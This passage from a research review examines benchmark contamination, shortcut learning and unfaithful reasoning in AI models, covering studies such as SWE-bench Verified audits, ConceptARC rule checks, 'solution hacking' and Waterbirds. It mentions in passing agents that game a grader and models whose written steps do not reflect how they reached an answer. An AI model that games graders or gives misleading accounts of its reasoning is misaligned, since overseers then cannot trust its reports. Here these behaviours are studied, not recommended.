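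Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new GSM1k problems. With about 1,200 problems in each set and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so chance can't plausibly explain an 8-point gap. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while the frontier models of the time showed little or no gap.

If contamination caused the gaps, models with larger gaps should also assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K. They tended to, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed hardly any gap, even though they gave the text a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by collecting training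 problems similar to those in the benchmark or by choosing the version of the model that scores best on it.

A model can have a clear gap and still solve many new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved over half of GSM1k. The absence of a gap doesn't mean that the training data was clean. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and its developer is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the strongest models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen GSM8K.

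### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on reported problems in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in 2024, and developers widely used it to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described two separate problems with it, contamination and faulty tests.

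To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced details of its description and fix, including exact line numbers. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. GPT-5 had access to the fixes and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in cases of strong contamination. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks are affected.

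The faulty tests are a different problem because they lower scores by rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. If all 82 tasks were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

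Contamination can help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. A skilled programmer without that knowledge would probably have failed. The pass is therefore poor evidence of programming skill, although the reasoning doesn't show that the model had memorised the whole fix.

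OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its search found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it publishes its own results.

### Familiar steps in new problems

A model may never have seen a problem but still have seen most of the steps in its solution. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested for this on multiplication, logic puzzles, and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They represented each solution as a graph of steps. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, one calculates 7 × 9 = 63, carries the 6, calculates 7 × 4 = 28, and adds the 6 to get 34. The same steps occur in 7 × 149, so a model trained on one problem has already seen part of the other.

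Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication and on the list problem, using nearly all examples up to a certain size, including about 1.8 million multiplications. It was almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every step. When GPT-3 answered a test problem correctly, chains of steps from that problem had appeared more often in the training data than when it answered incorrectly. The researchers conclude that the models mostly match parts of a problem to familiar calculations rather than learn a general procedure.

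The failure on larger problems is good evidence that GPT-3 had no reliable general method. The link between correct answers and familiar steps is weaker evidence, because common steps may also be easier. A model that used the right procedure but made more mistakes on rare steps would show the same pattern. Dziri and colleagues also acknowledge that they could establish only a correlation because they could not look inside the models.

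Dziri and colleagues found another sign of recall in the steps the models wrote. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82% of the correct final answers came after at least one wrong step. The models can't have got these answers by following their written steps. They may have recalled the answers, as Dziri and colleagues suggest, or calculated them another way.

### Documents that influence an answer

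Ruis and colleagues traced answers back to whole documents and came to a more favourable conclusion. The direct way to measure a document's influence on an answer is to train the model again without the document and compare the results. This is far too expensive, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving a document slightly more weight in training. Let $f$ be the log-probability of the answer, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ the model's loss on document $x$, $\theta$ the parameters, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The influence of $x$ is then

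$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x).$$

From right to left, the terms describe the direction in which the document pushes the parameters, how far they move given the curvature of the training loss, and how that movement changes the probability of the answer. A positive value means the document made the answer more likely.

For a model with billions of parameters, $H$ is too large to calculate. Ruis and colleagues approximated it by treating the layers as independent and leaving out the attention parameters. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million documents from the pretraining data by their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. To check the method, they removed influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained it. Accuracy fell more than when they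 removed the same number of documents at random.

For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, they almost never contained the answer, even when it occurred elsewhere in the sample. They often showed how to solve that kind of problem, for instance with a formula or code for calculating the slope of a line. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from these documents and were not retrieving stored answers.

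The evidence is limited because the 5 million documents are only a sample of the pretraining data, so an influential copy of an answer could lie outside it. The influence scores also cover the whole written solution, so a document may rank highly because it shows how such solutions are usually worded, not because the model learned the method from it.

These findings are compatible with those of *Faith and Fate*. Ruis and colleagues chose simple tasks that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, while Dziri and colleagues made problems harder until their models failed. A model can learn a procedure from worked examples and recall the result of each familiar step, much as people use memorised times tables in long multiplication. It can still fail when a problem needs more steps than it can carry out reliably.

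### Memorised puzzles that improve reasoning

Researchers can observe memorisation and learning together by controlling which examples a model is trained on. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. Bob's statement can't be true, because Ann would then be a knight who had said something false. Bob is therefore a knave, so Ann told the truth and is a knight.

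They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, then changed a statement in each puzzle so that the solution was different. Their memorisation score is

$$\text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency}),$$

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. This score isn't zero for a model that only makes careless mistakes. If such a model solves 80% of puzzles, and its mistakes are independent, it scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 without memorising anything. The comparison with puzzles outside the training set is therefore important. The scores were generally higher on training puzzles, reaching about 0.5 with eight people, so the models had memorised many of them.

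The same models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes, even when the training data contained only answers without explanations. Some of this gain could come from learning how to present an answer, but probably not all of it, because a model would learn that quickly and Llama's gains kept growing with further training.

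As training went on, Llama's memorisation score rose, but so did its consistency, the share of solved training puzzles that it could still solve after a change. Both can rise together because the score also increases with accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 95% and consistency from 20% to 50%, the score rises from 0.32 to about 0.48. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models memorised the puzzles and learned to reason about them at the same time.

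### What overlap proves

A correct answer is stronger evidence that a model has a general method when a model without one would be less likely to give it. Suppose a model with a general method solves 95% of new problems, and a model without one solves 20%. A correct answer to a new problem then multiplies the odds that the model has a general method by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If both models have memorised the problem, both will answer correctly, so the ratio is 1 and the answer is evidence neither for nor against a general method.

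A model may not have memorised every problem in its training data. If two models each remember half of the problems they have seen and try to solve the rest, the one with a general method gets 97.5% right and the one without gets 60%. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that a model has a general method by about 1.6, which is much weaker evidence than a correct answer to a new problem. A correct answer to a new problem rules out recall of that problem, but the model may still have used a shortcut.

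## Checking the method behind a correct answer

Some researchers examine how a model reached its answer. They read its written solution, ask it to state its rule, or test whether it can use the same rule in other ways. They are trying to separate what cognitive scientists call performance, which is a system's score on a test, from competence, which is the ability the test should measure.

### Fair comparisons with people

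Clever Hans performed well without being competent at arithmetic. A pupil who can add may also fail a test because the print is too small. Chaz Firestone applied this distinction between performance and competence to comparisons of people and machines in a 2020 article, and in 2026 Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf wrote about anthropocentric bias in tests of language models. A difference in scores is good evidence of a difference in ability only if the people and machines had comparable instructions, inputs and ways of answering.

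Small scoring details can change how models compare with people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles whose answers are grids of numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 60% of them under the usual scoring, and 72.5% when the researchers also accepted correct grids in the wrong format, such as those with slashes between the rows. People averaged 73%, but they drew their grids in an editing tool and so couldn't make formatting errors. Those errors accounted for nearly all of the apparent gap in reasoning between the model and people.

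People also use shortcuts. Crowd workers who wrote contradictions for language inference datasets often just added a negation, and students guess answers from the wording of multiple-choice options. Finding a shortcut in a model therefore doesn't show that the model differs from people unless we know how often people use shortcuts on the same problems.

### The rules behind correct grids

The puzzles come from ConceptARC, a simpler variant of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 tasks built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

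Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models to produce the new grid and state the rule in words, then compared these rules with those people had written in an earlier study. They graded a rule as intended if it captured the concept, unintended if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. Four raters who independently graded 192 of the rules agreed 85% of the time on average.

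In one task, the correct rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated it. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. Its rule fits the examples only by accident, because the colour numbers are arbitrary, and its grid was wrong. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude got the right grid by a different rule, taking the second smallest of the least frequent numbers.

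When colours were given as numbers, o3 solved 77% of the tasks, slightly more than people did. The table shows results from a setting where the models could also run Python code. All values are percentages, and the last three columns are percentages of the correct grids.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended or incorrect rule | Rule missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76 | 73 | 27 | 0 |
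| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 72 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| People | 73 | 74 | 7 | 19 |

The human figure of 7% is uncertain because the raters could not classify 19% of people's rules. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. The earlier study also collected no rules from people whose grids were wrong. People saw coloured images, not numbers, and someone given rows of digits might also start sorting them by size. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, and they make the narrower claim that a high score on these puzzles is not evidence of humanlike abstraction.

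Several rules usually fit a handful of examples, and Beger and colleagues don't call the unintended ones wrong. But in their figures, o3's output for the new grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one, even though the unintended rule had fitted every example. Harder tasks may account for some of the difference. However, o3's output matched its stated rule in 98% of cases, so most of these errors probably came from the rules themselves, which means that many of the unintended rules were shortcuts.

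When the tasks were presented as images instead of numbers, accuracy fell steeply and now understated how often the models had found the intended rule. o3 produced correct grids for 29% of the tasks but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini produced correct grids for 6% and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could state the rule correctly and still produce the wrong grid.

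A model doesn't always use the same rule when it repeats a task. Beger and colleagues ran 48 tasks three times, and a model's rule received the same grade in all three runs on only about 55% of the tasks. The overall proportions of the grades were stable, so the results are a better guide to how often a model uses unintended rules than to how it solves any particular puzzle.

Another test, on the original ARC puzzles, replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2's scores fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. Beger and colleagues suggest that the model had adapted to the usual number format through training on ARC tasks. Symbols may also be harder than digits for a language model to read and line up. A control that used digits in an unfamiliar way, for example by randomly reassigning colours to numbers, would help to separate the two explanations.

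### Ten tests of one rule

A model that uses a shortcut has a fair chance of solving a single test grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that generates new tasks for the same 16 concepts, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Each task has three examples and ten test inputs. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test inputs. It solved at least one input in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%.

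If the model either had the right rule for a task or got nothing right, it would have solved all ten inputs in 63% of tasks. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each input, it would have done so in about 1% of tasks ($0.63^{10}$). The real figure lies between these. The model may have found rules that work for only some inputs, or it may have found the right rule and made mistakes drawing the grids. Even a model that always had the right rule and drew 90% of its grids correctly would solve all ten inputs in only about 35% of tasks, if its errors were independent.

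Another experiment supports the first explanation, at least for a small network. Mondorf and colleagues trained a model with 18 million parameters from scratch on the three examples of each task, and it solved all ten inputs in 2% of tasks. With 24 examples per task, it solved all ten in 58% of tasks and got 77% of all inputs right. The extra examples rule out more of the accidental rules, but they also give the network more practice at drawing grids, so the result is not a clean test of the first explanation.

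Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal states after it had read each task's examples. They measured how often the states for two tasks that share a property were closer together than the states for two tasks that don't, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The figure reached 73% for tasks that apply the same operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, and fell by less than two points when they compared only tasks whose grids looked alike. It was 65% at the same layer for tasks built around the same concept, such as "inside and outside".

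So the model represents what kind of operation a task needs, across puzzles with quite different rules. This doesn't establish that it uses this information to produce the answer, and Mondorf and colleagues call the link correlational. The information also wouldn't be enough to solve a puzzle that involves recolouring, because the model has to work out which objects to recolour.

### Solution hacking

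In mathematics and science, a model usually writes out a solution that others can inspect. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use the term "solution hacking" for a correct answer that a model reaches by an invalid shortcut. (Agents that game a grader are a different problem, since there the score itself is false.) They classify a solution as hacked if it meets three conditions:

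1. The shortcut replaces an essential step that the problem should test.
2. It bypasses the ability in question and is not just another accepted way of using it.
3. The reasoning doesn't independently establish the answer, and shows at most that the answer is compatible with some of the conditions.

Whether a technique counts as hacking depends on how the model uses it. Trying out candidate answers is legitimate if the candidates cover every possibility, but not if the model stops at the first one that seems to fit.

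To measure this, Ren and colleagues had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts judged 35% of them hacked. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the study did not measure how often experts would disagree. The researchers then built a detector from three language models that vote on each solution, and applied it to 3,528 solutions by eleven models.

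The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems, and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition requires a right one. They also include weak models' solutions to the harder problems. For the strongest version in each model family, the rate rose from 2.2% to 26.3%.

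The share of *correct* answers that the detector flagged matters more for a benchmark score. These are some of the results, in per cent, on the competition and expert problems combined.

| Model | Correct | Flagged, as a share of correct | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48 | 21 | 38 |
| Kimi-K3 | 47 | 11 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34 | 24 | 26 |
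| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 44 | 6 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy but falls behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini once the flagged answers are removed. Part of Gemini's advantage is an artefact of the judging. Flagging a GPT-5.5 solution took two votes from three judges. Gemini is one of those judges and no model judges its own work, so flagging a Gemini solution took the votes of both other judges.

The detector is also far from accurate. It found 61% of the solutions that experts had called hacked, and wrongly flagged 17% of those they had called clean. Ren and colleagues argue that, because it missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, all their rates are lower bounds. This doesn't follow. If the true rate is $p$, a detector with these error rates flags a share of

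$$0.61\,p + 0.17\,(1-p).$$

The share of solutions the detector flags is below the true share $p$ only when $p$ is above about 30%. If 10% of a model's solutions were hacked, the detector would flag 21%. Its error rates seem to vary with the problems, since it flagged only 2.2% of the easy solutions, so this formula can't reliably correct the published figures. But for the models with the lowest rates, the true rate could be lower or higher than the published one.

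### When a search is a proper method

Ren and colleagues' main example is a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied neighbouring primes until the product matched. They call this hacking because the model used a numerical search instead of the number theory that the problem was supposed to test.

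Yet the answer is proven. A whole number can be written as a product of primes in only one way, so six primes with the right product must be the right six. The search is also certain to succeed on any problem of this kind. The product of six numbers lies between the sixth power of the smallest and the sixth power of the largest, so its sixth root always lies between the smallest and the largest. The method is therefore a general solution and doesn't meet the third condition for hacking. But it doesn't show the skill that the person who set the problem wanted to see.

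A model can reach a correct answer by guessing from a pattern. The formula $n^2 + n + 41$ gives a prime for every $n$ from 0 to 39, but $n = 40$ gives $41 \times 41$. A model that inferred from the first ten values that the formula always gives a prime would be wrong, yet it would still answer correctly if a problem asked only about a small $n$. Such a guess is a shortcut because the same method fails on other problems of the same kind.

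The label "hacked" covers both cases, and which one matters depends on what the answer is for. An engineer who needs the six primes can accept an answer found by search, but an examiner who wants to predict how the model will do on problems where search is impossible has good reason to discount it, since the model hasn't shown that it can do anything but search.

Ren and colleagues tested whether models that take shortcuts can do without them by instructing three models to avoid shortcuts and to say so when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of the instruction, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22% to 7% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were correct and not flagged fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, whereas it should have risen if the models had been able to derive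 the answers they had been guessing.

On the frontier problems, most of the lost points probably came from correct answers that the models had not derived. But about 40% of the loss (3.4 of 8.2 points) came from answers the detector had accepted, so the instruction also lowered the models' scores on problems they could solve properly. On competition mathematics, one version of the instruction raised the share of correct, unflagged answers from 52% to 56%, so the models had been able to solve more of these problems properly than they did without it.

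### Potemkin understanding

Another way to check a model's method is to test whether it can apply a concept that it can explain. An exam covers only a few of the possible questions about a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the error.

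In their formal version, an interpretation $f$ of a concept labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if it is a minimal set for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \text{implies} \quad f = f^*.$$

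A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. This doesn't hold for a language model, because its interpretation may lie outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, the set of possible human interpretations. When a model answers the keystone questions correctly but has the wrong interpretation, Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

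"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could apply concepts they had defined correctly, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme well, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. The "potemkin rate", which measures such failures after a correct definition, was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both generating and editing them.

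The 0.55 for classification is double the models' actual error rate, which was about 27%. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate so that guessing, which gets half of the classification questions right, would score 1. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that this inflates the numbers and makes the tables confusing. The scaling is defensible as a correction for guessing, but the 0.55 can't be compared directly with the two rates of 0.40, which are plain error rates.

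A more serious objection in the same post is that people, too, can often define a concept without being able to apply it. A student may recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and fail to find one in a simple game. If so, a definition isn't a keystone for people either, and models differ from people only in degree. Measuring that difference would require human scores on the same questions. Definitions are also poor keystones for language models because textbooks and websites repeat them so often that a model can recall one.

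Another weakness of the formal scheme is that it treats every mistake as a sign of a wrong interpretation. A poet who knows the rules of the sonnet can still write a line with a syllable too many. The GPT-4o example fits this kind of mistake quite well, since the model correctly classified its own word as not rhyming. The post's author sees value in measuring how often a model rejects its own examples of a concept, since detecting such contradictions requires no human standard.

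*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied this approach to ARC puzzles, where programs can check the answers. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, classify five pairs of grids as following it or not, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. Five models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%.

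Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passes each of five tests 85% of the time, independently, passes all five 44% of the time. The models did 7 to 18 points better than independence would predict, because a puzzle that is easy in one test tends to be easy in the others. For a fairer comparison, Beger, Yi and Mitchell took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and gave it five more tests on each. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five tests of the same kind. Using different kinds of test therefore exposes some failures that repeating one kind misses, but not many.

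They also report that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program and then got another test wrong, its answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is almost inevitable here, since a wrong answer will normally conflict with a correct program. Each test also took place in a separate session, so the model didn't have access to its program. Still, the result shows that a model can formulate a rule correctly in one session and fail to apply it in another, which is consistent with the changing rules in the repeated ConceptARC runs.

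### Stated reasoning as evidence

Most of these studies rely on what a model writes about its method. A written chain of steps is called faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test faithfulness by checking whether the steps are consistent with the answer, or by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) shows why consistency is the weaker test. The researchers trained small transformers to evaluate expressions with one intermediate step, in arithmetic that wraps around at 97. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, which gives 96. A model could get 96 from the intermediate step or directly from the original expression, and its output would look the same. If the researchers replace the 18 with 50, a model that uses the step answers 31, while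 a model that skips it still answers 96.

On clean training data, the models learned to use the intermediate step, although skipping it would have fitted the data equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since getting the answer from the intermediate step takes one operation and getting it from the original expression takes two. They then added random errors to the intermediate steps in the training data but kept the final answers correct. Above a certain error rate, the models increasingly ignored the step they had written and worked from the original expression. A model can therefore learn to write out steps that it barely uses to reach its answer, because the steps in its training data were unreliable.

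These networks are tiny, so we can't infer from the results how often large reasoning models do the same. Wang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues in which large models' reasoning depended on irrelevant features such as the order of the answer options.

In ConceptARC, the models' stated rules matched their grids in over 90% of cases, so they passed the consistency test. But the models wrote both the rule and the grid after long reasoning that the researchers didn't grade. A model could have found the grid in some other way and then written a rule to describe it. People can do this too, so the human rules have the same weakness.

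The detector for solution hacking has a similar limitation because it judges only the written solution. A model that guessed an answer and then wrote a plausible derivation could pass. Ren and colleagues recognised this risk when they told models to avoid shortcuts, so they let the models decline to answer to make hidden guesses less likely.

An admission of a shortcut is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a clean derivation is. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer, and there is little reason to doubt that it was guessing. A model may write a clean derivation after it already has the answer. If the derivation is valid, it still proves the answer no matter how the model found it, which is enough for a mathematician who only wants a proof.

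The method a model actually used matters for predicting what it will do on other problems, and changing its written steps is the better test of that method. Researchers could replace o3's stated rule with a different one and check which rule its grid follows. Even if the grid followed the new rule, this would show only that o3 can follow a rule it is given, not that it had originally used its own. To find out whether it had, researchers have to examine the model's computation, as they do when they trace circuits inside language models.

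## Training experiments with planted cues and attempts to remove them

In a training experiment, researchers plant a cue in the training data and decide how often it agrees with the label, whereas with a finished model they usually have to guess which cues the data contained. They train a network and then test it on data where the cue no longer agrees with the label in the same way. If they repeat this with the cue at 50%, 75% and 95% agreement and change nothing else, differences between the networks come either from the cue's reliability or from chance. Chance can have a large effect, as it did with the hundred copies of BERT, so each setting needs several runs. Attempts to remove a cue's influence also provide evidence, because a small repair that works narrows down where the fault was.

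### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the best-known dataset of this kind, Waterbirds, for their paper *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, while in the test set each kind appears equally often on both.

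Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the sizes of the four training groups but match them to the wrong groups. Only this arrangement fits the 95% split and the 56 waterbirds on land that Sagawa and colleagues report:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

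Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only 1.2 percentage points.

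A rule based only on the background would score 95% on average and 0% on both mismatched groups, so this network was also using the bird. It seems to have relied on the background first. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), its accuracy on the worst group was 7% on both training and test images. After 300 epochs, it was 100% on training images and 60% on test images. The network had partly learned to recognise birds on the wrong background and partly memorised the training images that were exceptions, much as in the artificial problem of Bayat and colleagues.

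Waterbirds also has an unintended class imbalance, as 77% of the training birds are landbirds. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) points out that this majority acts as another shortcut. Both the background and the class imbalance therefore bias a model against correctly classifying a waterbird on land, so the gap of 37 points does not measure reliance on backgrounds alone.

### Texture against shape

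Because ordinary photographs contain many features at once, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture by making images in which the two belong to different classes. A standard ResNet-50 labelled an image of a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence, whereas people mostly classify such images by shape.

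They then trained the same design on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which an image-editing method has removed the original textures. According to figures in Kirichenko and colleagues' paper, when shape and texture conflicted, the ordinary network chose shape 21% of the time and the one trained on stylised images 81%. Because both networks had the same design, the preference for texture came largely from the training images.

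The stylised training also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76% to 60%. Texture helps classify such photographs, and relying on it is a shortcut only if the task includes objects with unusual surfaces, such as a hairless cat.

### Which feature is easier to extract

Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found in *What shapes feature representations?* that networks don't always favour texture. They generated images that each had one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained networks on labels that two of these features predicted equally well. To see which features a network represented, they trained a linear classifier to predict each feature from the network's internal activations, a method known as decoding.

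After training, one of the two features was always much easier to decode than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order of shape and texture is the reverse of the ImageNet result. The features were ranked the same way before training, when the parameters were random. Training sometimes made the harder feature even harder to decode, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly.

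In another experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which requires an "exclusive or" calculation (true if exactly one of two inputs is true). The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but in some cases a less reliable easy feature still suppressed it. Decoding is limited as evidence because it measures what a network represents, which may differ from what the network uses to answer.

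Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured use directly. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Each artificial example has a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$, and the network receives

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

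where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label. The factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ control availability by making a feature larger or smaller.

In one setting, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, with a correlation of 0.6 between them within each class. The best possible classifier uses both. For these values the standard formula for its weights, $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, gives 1.03 for the core feature and 0.42 for the shortcut, so the core feature counts about two and a half times as much. Making the shortcut 64 times larger adds no information, and an ideal classifier would simply divide by 64. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as

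$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}},$$

where reliance measures how far the answers follow the shortcut and not the core feature.

When the shortcut was larger, the networks relied on it much more than the ideal classifier did, and could prefer it even though it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers. It was small in networks whose layers were purely linear, and proofs about gradient descent help explain the difference. A standard image network behaved similarly when the features were the colours of a circle and a square. It favoured the colour of the larger object, even when that colour was less reliable.

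Hermann and colleagues also built new versions of Waterbirds in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time and the background's reliability varied. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on mismatched images fell far more than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the bird, deleted patches of the background or removed the background's colour. The models therefore relied on the background partly because it covered so much of the image.

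The researchers set predictivity and availability independently in the artificial data, but the two are harder to separate in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that a cue's availability rose with its correlation with the label.

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted cues based on position and brightness, and found that reliance on them also depends on the type of network. Convolutional networks trained at low learning rates were somewhat resistant to these cues. Vision transformers, especially those not given the position of each image patch, made almost no use of the real content when a cue was present.

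### What the network learned earlier

Pretraining can change which feature a network relies on. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned language models on 20 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In each task's training data, a linguistic feature (such as the form of the main verb) and a surface feature (such as whether the sentence contains "the") both predicted every label. In the test sentences, the two features predicted different labels.

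They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published model, which had seen about 30 billion. Even the models with little pretraining could represent the linguistic features, but they mostly used the surface ones. Only the published model preferred the linguistic features fairly consistently. Learning to represent a feature evidently takes much less text than learning to prefer it, which may be why BERT could tell subjects from objects and still fail HANS.

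In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a cue's reliability early in training has a lasting effect. They laid textures over CIFAR-10 photographs and varied how often the texture matched the object. They then fine-tuned the networks on images where texture was a highly reliable cue. The table shows the percentage of the networks' answers that matched the object and the percentage that matched the texture, on images where the two belonged to different classes.

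| Texture matched object in early training | Before fine-tuning: object / texture | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
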